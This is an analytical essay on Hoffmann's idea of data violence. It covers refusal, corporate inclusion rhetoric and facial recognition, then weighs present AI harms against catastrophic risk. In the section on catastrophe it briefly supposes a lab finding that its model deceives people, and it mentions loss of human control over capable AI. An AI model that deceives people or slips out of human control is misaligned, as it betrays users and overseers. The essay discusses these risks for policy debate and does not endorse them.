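In facial recognition, however, inclusion can hurt people directly, because developers have to get the missing faces from somebody. Hoffmann cites a report that low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to diversify a dataset for Google. In 2019 the journalist Olivia Solon reported that IBM had taken nearly a million photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of software that scores how good pictures look, applies Hoffmann's warning to image generators. Developers use such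 scores to choose training pictures, and the researchers expect that software which lets in more pictures of women could lead to even more sexual deepfakes. They cannot tell whether the commercial generators people use to make these deepfakes rely on the software they audited.

### Refusal

Hoffmann's alternative is refusal, which means declining to collect certain data or build certain systems instead of trying to improve them. She helped to draft the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* at a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019. It pairs each of 32 refusals with a commitment. For example, the signatories refuse to let anyone keep using data about people for ever, and commit to laying it "to rest" when it no longer serves those people. They reject "always-on facial recognition systems" and "Big Tech's half-measures". They don't reject all data, and end by insisting that "we can make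 it and use it differently".

*The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023) includes a good example of how refusal might be built into a working product. Co-author Jas Rault describes Pollution Reporter, an app for people who live near the refineries of Ontario's Chemical Valley, on the land of the Aamjiwnaang First Nation. The app helps them connect health problems with particular companies and pollutants, but it collects no data about its users, so people can complain about a refinery without having to document an illness for a researcher.

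People can object to data violence and still support building more data infrastructure. In Pollicy's *Afro Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023), African feminists condemn "data violence and exploitation" and promise to lobby governments to invest in data infrastructure on the continent. People whose governments hold few usable records may reasonably worry more about having too little data than too much.

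Refusing is also easier for some people than for others. The Manifest-No states, "Not everyone can safely refuse or opt out without consequence or further harm." A traveller at a US airport may decline the body scanner, but officers will then give her the pat-down she was trying to avoid. Refusals that protect people in her position usually have to be collective, such as a city's ban on police facial recognition.

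It matters who refuses to collect data. In 2025, after an executive order on gender from President Trump, the Justice Department removed questions about gender identity from its national survey of crime victims. Researchers had used those questions to show that transgender people suffer violent crime at about four times the rate of others. Now that the government has declined to collect that data, the violence will be harder to see.

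The case for refusing a technology is strongest when the method itself does the harm. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) makes this case against facial recognition because it reduces a face to a set of numbers and a person's identity to the distance between such sets. More diverse training data wouldn't change this, so the paper recommends refusing facial recognition as a basis for rights and access. Supporters of the technology point to missing children and violent criminals. An argument about the nature of identity does little to answer a parent whose child the police might find. A convincing case for a ban would also have to show that the searches do more harm than good, or that the police could manage without them.

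In 2021 Hoffmann examined her own side in "Even When You Are a Solution You Are a Problem", subtitled "An uncomfortable reflection on feminist data ethics". *Terms of Inclusion* already suggests one reason for discomfort. A company can invite a feminist critic in and present her arrival as the solution, as Tinder did with its menu, and her influence then depends on the company continuing to recognise her.

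### Is "violence" the right word?

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to wide definitions of violence long before anyone applied them to data. In "The Idea of Violence" (1986), he criticised Galtung for counting as violence almost anything that keeps people from realising their potential. Coady wanted to reserve the word mainly for forceful injury. He worried that if one word covers both a massacre and an unjust tax system, people will assume the two are one problem with one solution.

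Hoffmann's cases need different solutions. Japanese Americans in 1942 needed the Census Bureau to refuse to give the army its tables, while transgender people on Tinder needed the company to deal with the users who were harassing them.

Bellanova, Irion and colleagues (2021) debate the same difficulty in *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence*. Kristina Irion asks whether scholars should reserve "violence" for algorithms that "mean and do harm" and find other words for unfairness and exploitation. She adds that if most uses of data are violent, the criticism may become meaningless, because there is no non-violent alternative to compare them with. Rune Saugmann replies that such lines are hard to draw in practice.

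Intention would be a poor test for data violence. The people who took the 1940 census were not planning an internment, but their records were dangerous because so little had to change before the army could use them. Hoffmann's broad term captures this kind of danger well. But her definition explains data violence as various kinds of "violences" without specifying what makes a harm violent, so it sets no limit on what counts. *Data Violence in Networked Environments* uses the same phrase for harm that social media users do to one another, and the NHSEB case applies it to translation software that picks sexist pronouns. "Representational harm" describes the pronouns better and is easier to defend.

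Hoffmann could reply that she never equated a menu with genocide. She argues that the talk around the menu makes other violence easier to accept. This causal claim needs evidence.

### What would count against her?

Hoffmann calls her set of documents "selective" and her reading of them "open-ended and provocative". She picked texts that praise inclusion, which is a sensible way to find out how companies talk, but it can't show that such talk led anyone to give up a protest. An experiment could test this more directly by telling half of a group that a company has made its facial recognition equally accurate for everyone, then asking the whole group whether the police should be allowed to use it. If the news made no difference to support for a ban, or increased it, that would count against her thesis.

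Two political decisions from 2020 give rough and mixed evidence of this. Washington State passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that requires vendors of facial recognition to let outsiders test it for accuracy across groups. The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium. This is very close to what Hoffmann describes, since equal accuracy took the place of refusing the technology. In Boston, though, research on who was missing from the data strengthened the resistance. City councillors cited the *Gender Shades* findings when they banned the city's own use of facial recognition.

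The companies' behaviour since then has also been mixed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to US police. Hoffmann was revising her article at the time and added a note that the long-term effects were unclear.

- **IBM** signed a contract in 2023, worth about £55 million, to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. It said this was not general-purpose facial recognition.
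- **Amazon** extended its one-year pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 a Justice Department inventory revealed that the FBI had started a project with Amazon's Rekognition software, which can find objects such as weapons in images as well as compare faces.
- **Microsoft** went furthest. In 2022 it began withdrawing tools that guess people's gender, age and emotions from their faces, and in 2024 it barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

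IBM's contract supports Hoffmann's suspicion of corporate promises. Microsoft's case is harder for her to explain, because the company promised in 2018 to make its gender-guessing feature more inclusive, then decided four years later that it should not offer the feature at all. The US airport security agency did something similar in 2023, when it installed scanner software that no longer needs an officer to press a "male" or "female" button. An improvement can also be a refusal when it consists of removing a category. Hoffmann could still say that Microsoft and the agency made these decisions on their own and can reverse them.

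The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) agrees with Hoffmann that a policy naming marginalised groups without protecting them can appear to have dealt with the problem. But it still calls for inclusion, made enforceable through funding, oversight and ways for people to seek redress. If users can enforce a duty, the company again bears the responsibility that Hoffmann says Tinder avoided.

### When companies stop talking about inclusion

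Since January 2025, several large technology companies have scaled back their inclusion efforts. Meta ended its main diversity programmes, Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups, and IBM dissolved its diversity team. President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes, and in July 2025 he told agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered diversity ideology.

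Hoffmann argued that inclusion benefits companies politically, partly by keeping regulators away. When inclusion began to attract the government's hostility instead, companies dropped much of it, as one would expect if she was right. But she also cites a stronger claim by the artist and theorist micha cárdenas, that a "diversity of representations" is integral to high-tech capitalism. The retreat counts against that claim, because the companies have managed well without the programmes. The retreat also suggests that the programmes did more than serve the firms. Their opponents, at least, believed that the programmes changed who got jobs.

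If Hoffmann's thesis treats both adopting and abandoning inclusion as ways for a company to protect itself, no company's behaviour could count as evidence against it. However, she groups hiring programmes, balanced datasets and gender menus together while saying that detailed user data is valuable to firms, which implies a more specific prediction that forms of inclusion that bring in data should outlast those that require a company to spend money or give up control. If the gender menus disappear as quickly as the hiring targets did, she was wrong about the purpose of inclusion.

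## What does her work imply about which AI harms to address first?

Some people who worry about AI would start with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and degrading search results. Others would start with AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over very capable ones. In her main publications, Hoffmann neither ranks AI harms nor takes a position on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, so any order of priority based on her work is an inference. The titles of her recent talks listed by the UW iSchool, "Bringing Up Bot" (2023) and "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding a Baby" (2025), don't indicate one either.

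The most relevant evidence is a paper about how organisations discussed the ethics of AI before any of them discussed slowing it down.

### Seven statements about ethical AI

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), examined seven public statements of principle from December 2015 to May 2018. Two came from OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A third was the announcement of an AI ethics board by Axon, which makes the Taser. Two more came from the Center for Humane Technology, which represented former technology employees, and FATML, which represented researchers on fairness in machine learning. The last two were the Montreal Declaration, drafted by academics in Montreal, and the Toronto Declaration, drafted by human rights groups such as Amnesty International.

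Greene labelled passages by theme and revised the labels as he read. For instance, he tagged a mention of academic credentials as "expertise", which he later divided into kinds such as technical and legal. Hoffmann and Stark then reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged, which sometimes sent the team back to the texts. They were looking for what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls a "moral background", the assumptions about what ethics is that lie behind particular rules. They found seven themes:

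| Theme | What it assumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal concerns, objectively measured | AI affects everyone, and experts can measure its harms | FATML wants developers to log errors and uncertainty |
| Expert oversight | Technical experts, helped by lawyers, should solve the problems | The Partnership separates "experts" from "other stakeholders" |
| Values-driven determinism | AI is coming whatever people do, yet its makers' values shape it | The Partnership expects AI to disrupt the labour market "undoubtedly" |
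| Design as locus of ethical scrutiny | Design decisions need scrutiny more than business decisions do | The Montreal group mentions the wealth of a few AI companies, then returns to design |
| Better building | The remedy for harmful technology is better technology | Axon's chief executive calls it naive to deny police new technologies |
| Stakeholder-driven legitimacy | Wide consultation makes a project ethical | Axon's board publishes reports but has no veto |
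| Machine translation | Ethical systems explain themselves | FATML wants developers to plan how to explain decisions |

"Better building" bears most directly on which harms to address first, because Greene and colleagues found that no statement offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest, with its statement that companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risks are too high or impossible to reduce. The finding is slightly too strong, because the Partnership also opposed technology that would violate human rights or international conventions, although that promise is too general to rule out any particular product.

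The three authors read OpenAI's Charter the same way. On their reading, it treats "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" as inevitable and their ethics as work for the experts who design and oversee them. But the phrase they quote about a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes from a promise that complicates this reading. If another such project comes close to building these systems first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing on safety grounds, though somebody would still build the system.

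Seven documents read mainly by one person cannot show how an industry behaves. In June 2018, a month after the sample ends, Google listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the applications it would not pursue. In 2019 Axon followed its powerless board's advice and kept facial recognition off its body cameras. Companies could evidently decide not to build a product, but they could also reverse those decisions. Google deleted its list in February 2025, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that recognise faces.

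Near the end of the paper, Greene and colleagues object that the statements trace all harm to poor ethics and bad design. They find other explanations equally plausible, including corporations that dominate politics without accountability and "the chaos of new, intelligent tools interacting in the wild". So Hoffmann's distrust of expert-led ethics does not commit her to the view that advanced AI is harmless or can only go wrong in ways somebody designed.

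### Where representational harm fits

When setting priorities, anyone who accepts Hoffmann's arguments would count harm from how systems depict and classify people even when nobody loses a job or a loan, let the people affected help define that harm, and ask whether to build a system before asking how to improve it.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, offer a way to do the counting. They reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types:

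- **Representational harms** include stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as natural.
- **Allocative harms** deprive people of resources or opportunities, such as housing or a job.
- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a product works worse for some groups. In one study, speech recognition programs got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
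- **Interpersonal harms** damage relations between people, as when a man used a car's app to track and disturb his former girlfriend.
- **Societal harms** include disinformation, job losses and damage to the environment.

A single event can involve several types of harm. When an airport scanner flags a nonbinary traveller, the two-button display denies them the chance to identify themselves, and the search that follows invades their privacy. Shelby and colleagues therefore warn against using their taxonomy to measure the total harm a system does.

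In a hypothetical city, cameras record the wrong gender for a million people and lead to ten wrongful arrests. An official tries to rank the two harms by multiplying the number of people affected by the severity of the harm. The misclassification ranks as worse if each instance is more than 1/100,000 as bad as a wrongful arrest; otherwise, the arrests do. Nobody can measure severity that precisely, so the ranking depends on the severity values the official chooses. This method also treats the harms as separate, though police may have stopped some of the ten people because their faces did not match the recorded gender.

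Most of the taxonomy's authors worked at Google, and they tested it on product managers, engineers, researchers and ethicists they knew. They acknowledge that it leaves out community advocacy and relies mainly on Western scholarship. This group resembles the narrow circle of experts that Greene, Hoffmann and Stark described, even though the taxonomy takes representational harm seriously. The taxonomy also has no entry for people losing control of a very capable AI system, the outcome that safety researchers fear most, so a regulator who used it as a checklist would overlook that risk.

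### Catastrophe and present injustice

The case for addressing catastrophic risks first rests on their scale and irreversibility. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. An employer whose hiring program rejected applicants unfairly can compensate them and replace the program, but no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

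*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, states the practical rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the claim that disaster lies in the future is now a weaker reason to put off addressing it.

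But applying the rule requires a probability, and there are no past extinctions from which to estimate that 1%. If the imagined loss is large enough, it will outweigh any present harm, however unlikely the loss is. The remedies may also be dangerous. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, the interviewer worries that heavy government controls would concentrate power among the firms with the best political connections. The interviewer is defending free speech and free markets, but anyone who shares Hoffmann's concern about who holds power should take the point seriously.

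AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a moderate case for addressing present harms. The organisation, which studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) the sole focus when today's models already need urgent governance. Its position has a practical advantage, because people can check whether a remedy for a present harm works, but can't do the same for a plan to prevent extinction. For example, when researchers changed what the American health program predicted, they could measure how far the racial disparity fell.

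Most of Hoffmann's examples are present harms, but her gravest cases are harder to use as an argument for addressing present harms first. The 1940 census did little visible damage to Japanese Americans until the army wanted to find them two years later. A critic who counted only present harms would have had no complaint in 1940. Objecting to the records then would have meant objecting to a dangerous capability before anyone had misused it, which is how safety researchers reason about advanced AI.

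Her criticism of the search for bad actors and bad data also applies to safety research. If a laboratory finds that its model deceives people and trains the tendency away, it has repaired a component. But any competitive pressure to release models before testing them properly remains, and will affect the next model too.

Hoffmann's work is much less useful to a regulator who has ten inspectors and must choose between two problems. "Data violence" covers both a degrading label and a database that could help a government round people up, and she offers no method for deciding which to address first, which leaves that decision to whoever writes the budget. Her arguments also don't show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. They give good reasons to count harms that a death toll omits, but not enough reason to put present harms first.

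### Does fear of catastrophe distract people?

Choosing between AI's immediate harms and its catastrophic risks would matter less if attention to one did not reduce attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

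Respondents worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, quotes the results.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story makes people forget about bias. But a survey respondent can worry about both catastrophe and bias, whereas a foundation cannot give the same money to two causes and a legislature has limited time for hearings. To find out whether catastrophe crowds out present harms in these institutions, researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and staff over several years.

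In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, such words appeared seven times, while "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The researchers conclude that OpenAI came to treat ethics as part of safety and lost much of its concern with justice in the process.

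Word counts are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. A report on racial bias in a chatbot could appear under "safety" without using the word "ethics", and raw counts also rise when a company publishes more. The researchers found a similar problem in their own data, where mentions of "policy" jumped in 2017 and 2018, largely because engineers use that word for the strategy a program learns during training. The label can still affect whom a company hires and consults, because someone looking for safety experts may never think of a scholar of disability or race.

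Research on collaboration suggests that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. These figures do not show hostility, since most specialists write with people in their own specialty. The two groups have sometimes met. In 2020 Hoffmann joined a panel on "Harms from AI research" at a workshop that also featured Carolyn Ashurst of GovAI, which studies the governance of advanced AI, according to the Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*.

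People who fear an AI catastrophe have a tactical reason to work with those who study present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But public concern is a poor guide to which harms to address first, especially on Hoffmann's view, because it can favour risks that nearly everyone can relate to over harms that few people experience, such as setting off an airport scanner because of their gender.

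### Proposals to slow AI

By 2026, whether to not build AI, or at least build it more slowly, had become a serious political question, largely because people feared catastrophe. Leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development.

A law limiting how fast AI capabilities may grow would address part of the 2019 criticism. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark objected that the statements examined design but not business decisions, and the pace of development is a business decision. A legal limit would also be harder to abandon than Google's list or Axon's restraint, and companies wouldn't have to risk an antitrust suit by agreeing on a limit themselves.

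But a speed limit still assumes that the technology is coming. It would do nothing about a benefits agency's fraud program or a police force's facial recognition, neither of which needs the most advanced models. Experts would still judge the danger, although they would answer to an elected government instead of a company. The 2019 paper ends with movements that did not wait for a model to become dangerous enough. Technology workers in the #TechWontBuildIt campaign opposed building software for war or immigrant detention, and the Movement for Black Lives wanted the money spent on police surveillance to go back to Black communities.

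Fear of catastrophe can still lead to bans on a scale that fairness campaigns rarely reach. Greene and colleagues recall a 1968 lecture by the philosopher Karl Popper on the moral responsibility of the scientist, which his audience understood to be about nuclear and biological weapons. Four years later, a treaty banning the development of biological weapons opened for signature by governments. Boston's ban on facial recognition, by comparison, applies to one city. People who share Hoffmann's aims therefore have a reason to help write laws meant to prevent catastrophe. A regulator with the power to halt a dangerous model could also halt a system that harms people by how it classifies them, if the law counts that harm as a danger.
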